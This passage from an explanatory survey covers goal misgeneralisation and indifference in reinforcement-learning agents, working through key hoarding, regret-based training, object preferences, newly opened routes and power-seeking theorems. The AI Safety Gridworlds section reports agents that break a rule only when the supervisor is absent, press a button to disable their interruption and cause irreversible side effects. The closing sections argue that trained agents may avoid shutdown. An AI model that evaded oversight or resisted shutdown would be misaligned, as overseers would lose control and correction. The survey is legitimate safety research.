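An agent can also overuse an object. Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist into Keys and Chests, a game based on an earlier proposal by Matthew Barnett. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, while test levels have twice as many keys as chests.

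In training, another key is always worth picking up because there is always another chest to open with it, so an agent could do well by looking for keys and opening chests on the way. At test time, half of the keys are useless. Langosco and colleagues report that agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, in a corner of the screen.

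The inventory mistake reduces the agent's reward much more than the detour does. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour for unnecessary keys would make the last chest worth only about 5% less. An agent that never returns from the corner of the screen gets no reward for that chest.

Langosco and colleagues do not report how often agents hoarded keys. They report that the average return was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels, but hoarding is not the only possible cause. Chests are scarcer in the test levels, so an agent that wandered through the maze would also take longer to find one. A count of the keys collected after the agent had enough for the remaining chests would be better evidence, especially alongside the same count for a random agent.

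Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison in another game. Their agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact but earns no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step test episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters early. Those trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 200-step episodes picked up shields about as often as a random agent. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same way as those trained on 200-step episodes.

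In both kinds of hoarding, the agent can recognise the object, reach it and pick it up, and it continues to do so after the object has stopped being useful. This is the opposite of walking past a useful lever. If using an object was part of earning reward in training, a designer cannot assume that the agent will leave it alone when using it no longer earns reward.

The agent may hoard keys partly because it cannot tell when a key is surplus. To stop at the right time, a policy has to compare the keys it holds with the chests that remain. The training levels never required this comparison because they always had more chests than keys, so the network may be unable to make it. The hoarding is therefore not enough to show that the agent pursues keys for their own sake.

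### How often the telling levels must appear

Two per cent of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but that figure does not carry over to every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the percentage of "distinguishing" levels in three grid worlds modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues. A level is distinguishing if an agent can follow the wrong rule perfectly and still fall short of the best return. CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle usually meet this definition, but ordinary ones do not.

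They first used standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of the mixture was distinguishing levels when the agents learned the intended rule.

| Grid world | Wrong rule | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | 1% |
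| Keys and Chests | Collect too many keys | 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, agents did well in ordinary levels but poorly in those that distinguish the wrong rule from the intended one. Agents can therefore keep following the wrong rule even when some training levels penalise it.

This can happen because training is judged by the average return across levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that follows the wrong rule loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can stop at a policy that follows the wrong rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this argument.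 The proof shows that such a policy is possible, but whether training finds it also depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

One training method gives rare levels more weight by using regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy achieves. Suppose an agent that goes straight to the cheese in one level earns 0.9, while an agent that goes to the corner misses it and earns nothing. The second agent's regret is 0.9. If only one level in a hundred is like this, such levels add only 0.009 to the average regret. But if the training method looks for high-regret levels and repeats them, the agent soon faces many levels in which going to the corner fails.

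Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. One saves and replays high-regret levels, and the other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of them. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions of both methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, while standard training needed 10%. When given the exact best possible return, ACCEL worked well in all three grid worlds at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

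The best possible return is usually unknown in practice, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieves a high return there by chance. The estimate therefore stays low, and so does the estimated regret, even though the agent handles these levels badly.

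The regret-based methods also need a source of distinguishing levels. When the original mixture contained none, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Edits can rearrange cheese, keys and chests because the game already has them, but they cannot add an object that nobody has programmed, such as a lever.

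## New kinds of object and newly opened routes

Suppose every lever in training was a green bar, and the gate in the test room opens when the agent pulls a red ring on the wall. A frozen policy will pull the ring only if its response to green bars carries over to an object that looks different. If the ring does something that no object in training did, its resemblance to familiar objects can't help, and the agent has to find out what the ring does by trying it. Researchers have mostly studied unfamiliar appearances and unfamiliar effects in separate experiments.

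### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young (2026) measured how training on one object affects an agent's pursuit of others in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned in computer-generated 8×8 mazes, each with one goal object. The object was black, red or blue, and its shape was a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for every other step.

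Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each for 3 million steps, then trained copies of them on a second goal for another 3 million. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. The researchers later raised the total to 298 by adding agents that had trained with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward.

For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze. They added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first within 200 steps.

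They then gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If the scores of objects $A$ and $B$ are $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent picks $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs produced a ranking that correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This figure excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The agents never had to choose between two goals during training, so their training did not require this consistency.

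Brown and Young conclude that agents typically don't pursue most objects, even though they rank them consistently. They report no overall rate for episodes in which the agent reached neither object, but their scores give some indication of it, because they treat "neither" as a third competitor with a score of zero. For example, if an agent reaches $A$ in 30 episodes, $B$ in 10 and neither in 60, it prefers $A$ to $B$ by three to one, but "neither" beats $A$ by two to one, so $A$'s score is about −120. The average score across objects was negative. Agents whose training goals had covered more colours and shapes pursued more of the objects.

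In a maze this small, an agent moving at random would probably reach one of the two objects within 200 steps. An agent that reached neither may therefore have got stuck or moved back and forth, rather than explored the maze and left the objects alone. The test also had no correct answer, since Brown and Young never specified what a green circle should be worth.

### Shape, colour and earlier goals

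Shape usually had more influence than colour on which new objects an agent pursued. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which mostly pursued red objects. The cross attracted agents more than any other feature, and black attracted them least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Brown and Young note that the preference for shape matches a known bias of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used.

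Earlier goals also continued to affect an agent's preferences after the second stage of training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, however, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent had a stronger preference for red and only a weak one for crosses.

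Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that has ten latent variables, in place of the 4.8 million weights of the real network. The model describes an object by a list $\phi$ of ten ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape, and computes its value as

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here $w$ is the list of latent variables, and $S$ is a matrix that describes how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one feature carries over to another. With objects $a$ and $b$ in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

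$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}}$$

and the 1 in the denominator accounts for episodes in which the agent reaches neither.

To predict how an agent will behave, Brown and Young simulate its training on $w$. Each stage raises the value $v_g$ of its goal, whose features are $\phi_g$, until the value reaches a fixed level $v^*$, which is about 1.43 in the fitted model. Without distractors, the change in $w$ is

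$$\Delta w = \frac{v^* - v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi_g$$

This formula accounts for the effects of earlier goals. An update for the second goal changes $w$ only in the direction $S^{T}\phi_g$, so the agent keeps most of what it learned about unrelated features. If the second goal shares a feature with the first, $v_g$ is already high when the second stage begins, so the difference $v^* - v_g$ is small and the agent learns little about the new feature.

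The fitted numbers also yield predictions for particular pairs of objects. For an agent trained only on a red cross, they work out as follows:

| Objects in the maze | Reaches the first | Reaches the second | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross and red ring | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| Green circle and green hollow diamond | 10% | 18% | 71% |

These percentages are calculations from the model, not counts of what agents did. On average, the model puts about 20 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcome, so the table is only a rough guide. It suggests that an agent offered two objects with no familiar feature would most often reach neither.

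The model uses 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents and picks the more popular object in 88% of pairs that are not near-ties. Accuracy falls to 77% when the model includes only the last stage of training, which is further evidence that early goals persist. It is 87% when the model includes both stages but not their order. Each agent trained only once, with the same algorithm and type of network, so the results may not hold for other designs.

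### Recoloured trees and cows

Objects in Brown and Young's mazes served only to end the episode. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game based on Minecraft, the agent needs objects for particular purposes. It cuts trees for wood, uses the wood to build a table and tools, and mines stone and coal with the tools. It also has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, and it gains 0.1 for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses.

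In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022), Stanić, Tang and colleagues gave the objects that agents use most often, such as trees, cows and stones, four colour variants each, including the original. All four worked the same way. In the hardest test, agents trained for 1 million steps with only the original variant and then played with only the other three. In easier versions, the new variants also appeared in training, at various frequencies.

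The table gives average Crafter scores over ten training runs. The object-centred agent divides the image into patches the size of the game's objects and learns which patches to attend to.

| Share of each new variant in training | Standard network, new variants | Network with memory, new variants | Object-centred network, new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 7.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
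| 4% | 9.1 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 16% | 10.0 | 11.4 | 10.6 |

Agents trained only with the original variant scored 10.5, 10.7 and 11.1 on it, so all three types lost a good part of their score when the colours changed. Rare exposure to new variants helped the network that had memory a lot, even when each variant made up only 1% of objects. The object-centred network scored highest with completely new colours, but its lead was small. A much larger standard network scored 7.7, and the standard deviations were around 1.

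A score of 7 or 8 does not mean that agents recognised most of the new objects. Stanić and colleagues say that the agents in the hardest test relied on chance or on objects that hadn't changed, such as water. The Crafter score is also hard to translate into lost abilities. If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$, the score is

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)$$

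If the success rate for one achievement falls from 100% to 0%, this score falls by 19%. If three achievements fell this far, the score would drop from 10.7 to about 5.7, close to the drop seen in the network with memory. But achievements depend on one another. An agent that does not recognise trees cannot collect the wood it needs to make tools for mining stone, so a failure with one kind of object can look like a failure with several.

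All of these agents were also far from mastering the game. When Stanić and colleagues trained the standard network for 20 million steps instead of 1 million, its score in the ordinary game rose from 10.3 to 29.1. They did not repeat the colour test with the agents trained for longer.

### A tool that looks like something else

In the trap-tube task, a classic experiment on animal intelligence, an animal has to push food out of a tube with a stick without letting it fall into a trap. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) turns the task into a 12×12 grid world. The agent can move, grasp the tool and carry it. It cannot enter the tube, but it can use the tool to get the food out through an exit. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the food within 50 steps and 0 otherwise.

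Wenke and colleagues changed the basic puzzle in three ways:

- They varied the layout, including the tool's position and the tube's size and orientation.
- They gave the tool, tube, trap, exit and floor random colours.
- They disguised the tool by swapping its appearance with that of another object, such as the trap. The disguised tool still worked as a tool.

In the first experiment, agents trained only on the basic puzzle. Agents using PPO alone never solved it in five training runs. With a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, they solved it in all five runs, after an average of 102,000 episodes. But none of these agents could solve a changed puzzle, except when the random changes happened to reproduce the original.

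In the second experiment, agents trained on puzzles that combined all three changes. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles they solved.

| Changes in the test puzzles | PPO | PPO with curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0% | 2% |
| Colours | 0% | 0% |
| Disguise | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Layout and colours | 0% | 0% |
| Layout and disguise | 7% | 29.7% |
| Colours and disguise | 19.4% | 33.1% |
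| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wenke and colleagues took them from the point in training at which each agent did best. In the last row, the tool's disguise is chosen from four kinds of object, one of which is the tool itself, so some puzzles have an undisguised tool. Those puzzles are the same as the ones with only new layouts and colours, none of which the agents solved. The successes in the last row must therefore have come from puzzles in which the tool really had swapped its appearance. Disguising a tool should make it harder to find, so perhaps some of the swaps accidentally made the food easier to reach. It would be risky to conclude from the 24.4% that the agents understood what a tool is.

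If a tool is disguised as a trap and a trap as a tool, recognition is not enough. The agent can tell them apart only by grasping one and seeing whether it moves.

### A gap in the wall

An agent can discover a new function only if it goes where it could observe that function. After training, a policy that has found a reliable route keeps to it, so the agent stops visiting places where an easier route might open up. It can miss the new route even if its weights can still be updated, because it collects no experience that would change them.

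Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* illustrates a newly opened route with the shortcut maze. A wall separates the start from the goal, with a gap only at its left end, and the shortest route through that gap takes 16 steps. After 3,000 steps of learning, a second gap opens at the right end and shortens the trip to 10 steps, while the old gap stays open. A version of the maze in a course assignment on CoCalc gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and uses a discount factor of 0.95. The old route is therefore worth $0.95^{16} = 0.44$ and the new one $0.95^{10} = 0.60$, so the new gap is worth much more than the lever was.

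The agent in this example uses Dyna-Q. It belongs to a family of methods, called Dyna, that Sutton introduced in 1990, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses the model to plan while it continues to act. Dyna-Q keeps a table with an estimated return $Q(s,a)$ for each square and move. When a move leads from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

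The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The agent also stores the outcome of the move. Between real moves, it replays stored outcomes and applies the same update to them. This planning lets it learn a good route from relatively few real steps.

Planning causes problems when the stored outcomes are out of date. Suppose the agent tried to go up at the right end of the wall before the gap opened. It stored the outcome "same square, reward 0", and every replay repeats it. Only another real attempt would correct the record, but the agent goes left because its estimates are based on that record. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Dyna-Q never switched to the new route.

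Random moves make little difference. Suppose the agent picks a random direction one time in ten, so each particular move against its plan has a probability of 0.025. To reach the new gap from the start, it must move right five times and then up once, all against its plan. The probability of making these six moves in a row is $0.025^6$, or about 1 in 4 billion. It could also get there with planned moves in between, but those tend to take it back to the left.

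### Paying the agent to check again

Dyna-Q+ solves this problem by adding a bonus during planning for moves that the agent hasn't tried recently. If the agent last made a move $m$ steps ago, planning treats its reward as

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{m}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant. Afzali, in *Dyna-Q+*, describes the bonus as a form of scepticism about whether the stored model is still accurate.

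If $\kappa = 0.001$ and the agent last tried going up at the right end of the wall 3,000 steps ago, the bonus for that move is 0.055. According to the stored outcome, the agent would stay in the same square and could collect the bonus again, so planning gives the move a value of $0.055/(1-0.95)$, or about 1.1. The square is six steps from the start, so the value at the start is $1.1 \times 0.95^6 = 0.81$. This is more than the 0.44 for the old route, so the agent goes to the wall and tries the move again. If the gap is open, the agent stores the new outcome and planning soon finds the shorter route. If the gap is still closed, the bonus returns to zero and starts to grow again.

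The bonus has this effect only if it is part of planning. Weatherwax (2005) tested a variant, from one of the textbook's exercises, that uses the bonus only to choose the next move, and it failed to find the new route. A large bonus at the far end of the wall does not raise the value of walking towards it in this variant, so nothing leads an agent at the start to go there.

Dyna-Q+ can also do better than Dyna-Q before the environment changes. A course solution from Harvey Mudd College suggests that its extra exploration finds a better first route, while Dyna-Q settles early on a poor one. However, the agent also keeps checking walls that never open, which wastes a few steps each time. Checking whether a fire is still hot could do much more harm.

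Both methods keep updating their tables throughout the experiment, so the shortcut maze is not a zero-shot test.

### Changing the rules of a grid world

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for testing how agents respond to such changes. It changes the rules of a grid world at a chosen point in training, while the goal, the set of actions and the format of the observations stay the same. Balloch and colleagues classify the changes by whether they affect objects or actions, whether they involve a property of one thing or a relation between several, and their effect on the length of the best solution. The table gives examples from the tool's eleven built-in changes.

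| Best solution after the change | Change to an object | Change to an action |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | A door needs two keys instead of one | The agent must give the "pick up" command twice |
| About as long | A different key opens the door | The agent can handle only blue objects instead of only yellow ones |
| Shorter | A locked door no longer needs a key, or lava becomes harmless | The agent can pick up objects from two squares away |

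Balloch and colleagues point out that an agent may keep fetching a key for a door that no longer needs one. This resembles the case of the surplus keys in Procgen, except that the door key was essential in training.

One of their measures, resilience, corresponds to a zero-shot test. It is the old policy's score in the changed world minus a random agent's score there. After a different key began to open the door, a PPO agent's resilience was only 0.053, on a task where success earns close to 1. With another 300,000 steps of training, its score recovered to about 0.8. Resilience is much less informative when a new route opens, because the old route still works and a frozen policy that misses the new one scores as well as before.

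### Harmless lava

In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) used NovGrid to test whether agents that keep learning can find a newly opened route. In their 8×8 maze, a pool of lava lay along the side nearest the goal. During training, stepping into the lava ended the episode, so the agents learned to go around it. The lava then became harmless but looked the same.

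They compared three agents:

- PPO learns directly from its own experience and has no model of the environment.
- DreamerV2 trains a neural network to predict what will happen next, and its policy learns only from these predictions.
- WorldCloner, their own system, combines a PPO policy with a list of explicit rules, such as "moving forward into an empty square changes the agent's position by one".

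WorldCloner stops learning once its policy and rules have settled. If the same rule then fails twice in a row, or the same situation produces repeated wrong predictions, it starts learning again. It can correct a rule after a single observation. The policy then trains on 60% real experience and 40% experience simulated with the corrected rules.

PPO and DreamerV2 had no way to detect a change, so Balloch and colleagues kept both agents learning throughout. The results below therefore don't come from frozen policies. The table gives the number of steps each agent needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

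| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 adapted well when its old solution stopped working, but in several runs of 2.5 million steps it never found the way across the harmless lava. Balloch and colleagues attribute this to the same circular problem that affects Dyna-Q. The network still predicted that lava was dangerous, so the policy avoided it and never gathered the experience that would have contradicted the prediction. DreamerV2 was therefore acting on a false prediction, and its behaviour doesn't show that it was indifferent to a shorter route.

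PPO and WorldCloner discovered the change because their policies still varied slightly, which occasionally took them into the lava. Both still needed more than 25,000 steps to begin reacting. WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, but this did not help until it had made that observation.

The reported adaptation times are only approximate. Balloch and colleagues say they counted an agent as adapted when it reached 95% of its final performance. In the lava test, PPO and WorldCloner scored 0.972 before the change and 0.991 at the end, so they already met that standard before they changed their route. The reported times must therefore be based on another criterion or a differently scaled score. The new route added only about 0.02 to the return, as the lever did, so an agent that never found it lost almost nothing.

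### Exploration that fades

If a policy misses new routes because it no longer explores, a method designed to encourage exploration might help. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) compared eleven such methods, all built on PPO, on several changes to the environment, including one that made lava harmless. Balloch's *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024) presents the same line of experiments. The agents again kept learning after the change. With some methods, they found the way across the lava and raised their scores, but with others they never found it.

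The curiosity bonus that had enabled Wenke and colleagues' agents to solve the tool puzzle was one of the methods that did not consistently find the new route. This is not very surprising, because the bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, and few of these remain after long training in the same maze. If the agent has learned to predict that lava ends the episode, it would have to step into the lava before the bonus could reward it for being wrong. A bonus that grows with the time since an action was last tried, like the one in Dyna-Q+, does not require the agent to have already noticed a change.

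Adding noise to the network's weights was not reliable either, although it adapted well when a different key opened the door. In that test, the agent's usual route took it to a door that stayed shut, whereas with harmless lava its usual route still reached the goal.

The paper also warns that most or all of the methods might miss the new route if exploration decreased during training, as it often does in practice. In that case, how often an agent crosses the lava depends partly on when the designers stopped its exploration. The same network might avoid lava indefinitely under one training schedule and start to cross it under another, even if it would gain the same amount on the other side.

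## Telling indifference from inability

An agent that keeps walking around harmless lava may be indifferent to the shorter route or mistaken about the danger. Even true indifference is not always good news, because it comes in two kinds with opposite consequences for safety:

- Indifference to opportunities. The agent could use something to its advantage but doesn't, however large the gain. Suppose a second lever in the room adds a point to the score without the agent going near the goal. An indifferent agent would leave this loophole unused, even if nobody had thought to close it.
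- Indifference to things that training never penalised. Suppose a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and breaking it costs the agent nothing. An indifferent agent will walk through the vase whenever that saves a step. It may ignore a warning light for the same reason.

The same policy can be indifferent in both ways, so an agent that leaves loopholes alone may still break vases.

### Boxes, warnings and off switches

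Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built an early set of tests for such behaviour in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent receives an ordinary reward, while a second score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it does what the designers want. In each world, the researchers trained A2C, which uses a policy gradient, and Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action, for a million steps. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since returned to these grid worlds with language-model agents.

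In one world, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, or take a longer route and push it sideways, which is reversible. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step costs 1. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the exact scores:

| Route | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
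| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Go around and push it sideways | 43 | 43 |

Both agents could handle the box well, but they learned to disregard whether it could be moved back because doing so saved them two steps. Further training on the same reward would not correct this. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent usually loses reward when it cannot cope with its environment, so training pushes it to improve, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to fix the fault.

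Because the reward favoured the corner by two points, the experiment doesn't show whether the box's fate influenced the agent's choice. An experimenter could make the two routes equally long and mirror the room. If the agent kept turning left whichever side the corner was on, the box's fate would have no visible effect on its choice.

In another of these worlds, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and a separate signal gives its distance from the nearest water. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Leike and colleagues explain that neither algorithm had a way to handle the signal, which makes this closer to inability than to indifference. In a third world, agents lost 30 points for crossing a certain tile, but only while a supervisor was present. The same two algorithms did learn to respond to this signal, and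 their agents took the short path across the tile whenever the supervisor was absent.

The off-switch world comes closest to the kind of indifference designers want. The agent's path crosses a tile that stops it half the time, and a stopped agent loses a point per step until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow learned not to, although pressing it would have raised its average return considerably.

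Rainbow's behaviour depends on which action it records when it is interrupted. When the agent tries to go left at the interruption tile, the mechanism overrides this with "up", which leaves it where it is. If the learning algorithm records "up", the estimated value of "left" stays high, because every recorded move to the left got through. The interruption therefore never lowers the estimated value of the corridor, and pressing the button seems to waste steps. Leike and colleagues had to modify their program to record the action this way. The agent was able to press the button, but the learning rule prevented its estimates from reflecting the benefit.

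By contrast, A2C and Rainbow failed in the lava world because they could not cope with a changed layout. After training, the experimenters shifted a bridge over the lava by one square, and the agents' average scores were then −78.5 and −72.5, respectively. In some cases the agent ran straight into the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Avoiding lava had been part of earning reward throughout training, so indifference to it is unlikely to explain the failures.

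### Why an agent might leave reward alone

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect some indifference to opportunities. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, that do not plan with a model of the environment. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which need not have been about reward. In Turner's view, the common description of agents trained with these methods as trying to maximise reward confuses what the training algorithm does with what the trained agent pursues.

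Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. At those moments, the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so training strengthens responses such as grasping the trash in front of it. If the robot later discovers that the button controls its training, it still has no reinforced tendency to press it. Training could have produced that tendency only if the robot had already been acting with the button or the reward in view.

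Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training favours anything that reliably accompanies reward just as strongly. If the goal is always the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for obtaining reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the best policy, but Turner argues that they rely on far more exploration than a real agent would carry out, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

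Turner also proposes identifying a "reward optimizer" by its choices. An agent qualifies if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, even if its network doesn't explicitly represent reward.

The main published disagreement is over how many systems the argument covers. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to a discussion forum, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. One example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches possible moves for those that lead to a win. Turner has since accepted that language models are a harder case too, because they already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes an agent whose training has ended, which only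 chooses actions, from one still learning, whose aims can change as it acts. An agent that ignores the reward button while its policy is frozen could come to seek it if learning resumes.

Turner's argument gives less reason to expect an agent to ignore the lever that opens the gate. That lever gives access to the goal square, and training reinforced the agent for reaching that square. If the agent has learned to pursue the goal square and can predict that the lever opens the gate, it has a reason to pull the lever. The argument applies more directly to the second lever, which adds a point without bringing the agent any closer to the goal.

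Turner gives another reason why a capable agent might leave the reward button alone. The agent could foresee that pressing it would change what it pursues, and refrain in order to protect its current aims. This would not be indifference, because the agent's choice would depend on the consequences. If pressing the button came to serve those aims, the agent might press it.

### What training leaves open

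Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that a trained agent learns some goal, which may not be to optimise the training reward. They represent a goal as a reward for each state, and define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the agent took the best action in every state it visited in training. For CoinRun, this set contains goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level.

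States that the agent never visited can have almost any reward without affecting this match. Suppose the agent finds itself in such a state and can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state, which pays its reward once. If the agent carries on, it can reach other new states and return to some of them again and again. The expected discounted number of visits to one of these recurrent states is

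$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t = s_{\text{rec}})\Big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. If the agent can get there in one step and stay, then $V = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The proof works by exchanging rewards:

1. Take any compatible goal under which shutting down is best. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than every recurrent state with $V > 1$, because those states could pay more than once.
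2. Swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of one such recurrent state. Carrying on is now better than shutting down.
3. The new goal is still compatible with training, because the swap affects only states that the agent never visited.
4. If there are $n$ such recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown yields $n$ different goals that favour carrying on.

At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three recurrent states the share is at least 75%, and with 99 it is at least 99%. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result:

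- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The random draw is the hardest of these to defend. Brown and Young found that their agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects depended on prominent features and on earlier training goals, so learned goals can be far from a random sample. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that use simpler features or supply more frequent feedback. Such tendencies could make agents either more or less likely to avoid shutdown than the theorem suggests.

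The assumption about negative rewards also matters. If an agent loses a point for every step it continues, as in the grid worlds of Leike and colleagues, returning to a state many times multiplies the loss, and shutting down may be the better choice.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists this work among "power-seeking theorems". It cautions that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give limited support to the general claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power. But it argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

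The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its goal in a state it has never seen. The lava-world agents could not cope with a bridge that had moved by one square. The theorem therefore can't predict whether a particular frozen policy will pull an unfamiliar lever, but it shows why an agent's failure to use a lever in training would be weak evidence about a more capable agent. If the agent never visited the states where the lever matters during training, goals that favour pulling it can fit the training record as well as goals that don't.

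Turner's argument and this theorem conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An agent could not care about reward itself and still avoid shutdown to pursue some other goal. The lever case depends on whether the policy has learned a goal it can pursue in unfamiliar rooms, or only a set of responses to familiar ones.

### Three conditions for one lever

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. As Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) recount in *Latent learning*, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they ran to the right places. The rats had learned where the food and water were, even though they had shown no interest in them.

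Lampinen and colleagues argue that AI systems usually lack latent learning, the ability to learn information that doesn't serve the current task. They also found that systems could use past experience more flexibly when a perfect retrieval mechanism supplied the relevant episodes. If they are right, an agent that has often walked past a lever it didn't need will probably not have learned what the lever does, so a later failure to use it is more likely to reflect inability than indifference.

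The rats' behaviour became informative when the experimenters changed what the food and water were worth to them. A similar test for the lever could have three conditions. The experiment and all its numbers are invented.

The agent first trains in rooms without levers, although its network has an output for pulling. A copy of the agent then practises in small rooms where pulling a lever to open a gate is the only way to reach the goal. The experimenter freezes both sets of weights and counts the share of test episodes in which the agent pulls a lever:

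- Condition A: the lever is new. The original agent enters a room where pulling the lever opens a shorter route, but the long way round is also open.
- Condition B: the agent has practised, and pulling helps. The copy enters the same room.
- Condition C: the agent has practised, but pulling is useless. The copy enters a room where the gate already stands open, so a pull only wastes a step.

The room in condition C has to look different from the one in condition B, because a frozen policy cannot respond to a hidden change in what the lever does.

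| A: new | B: practised, helps | C: practised, useless | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
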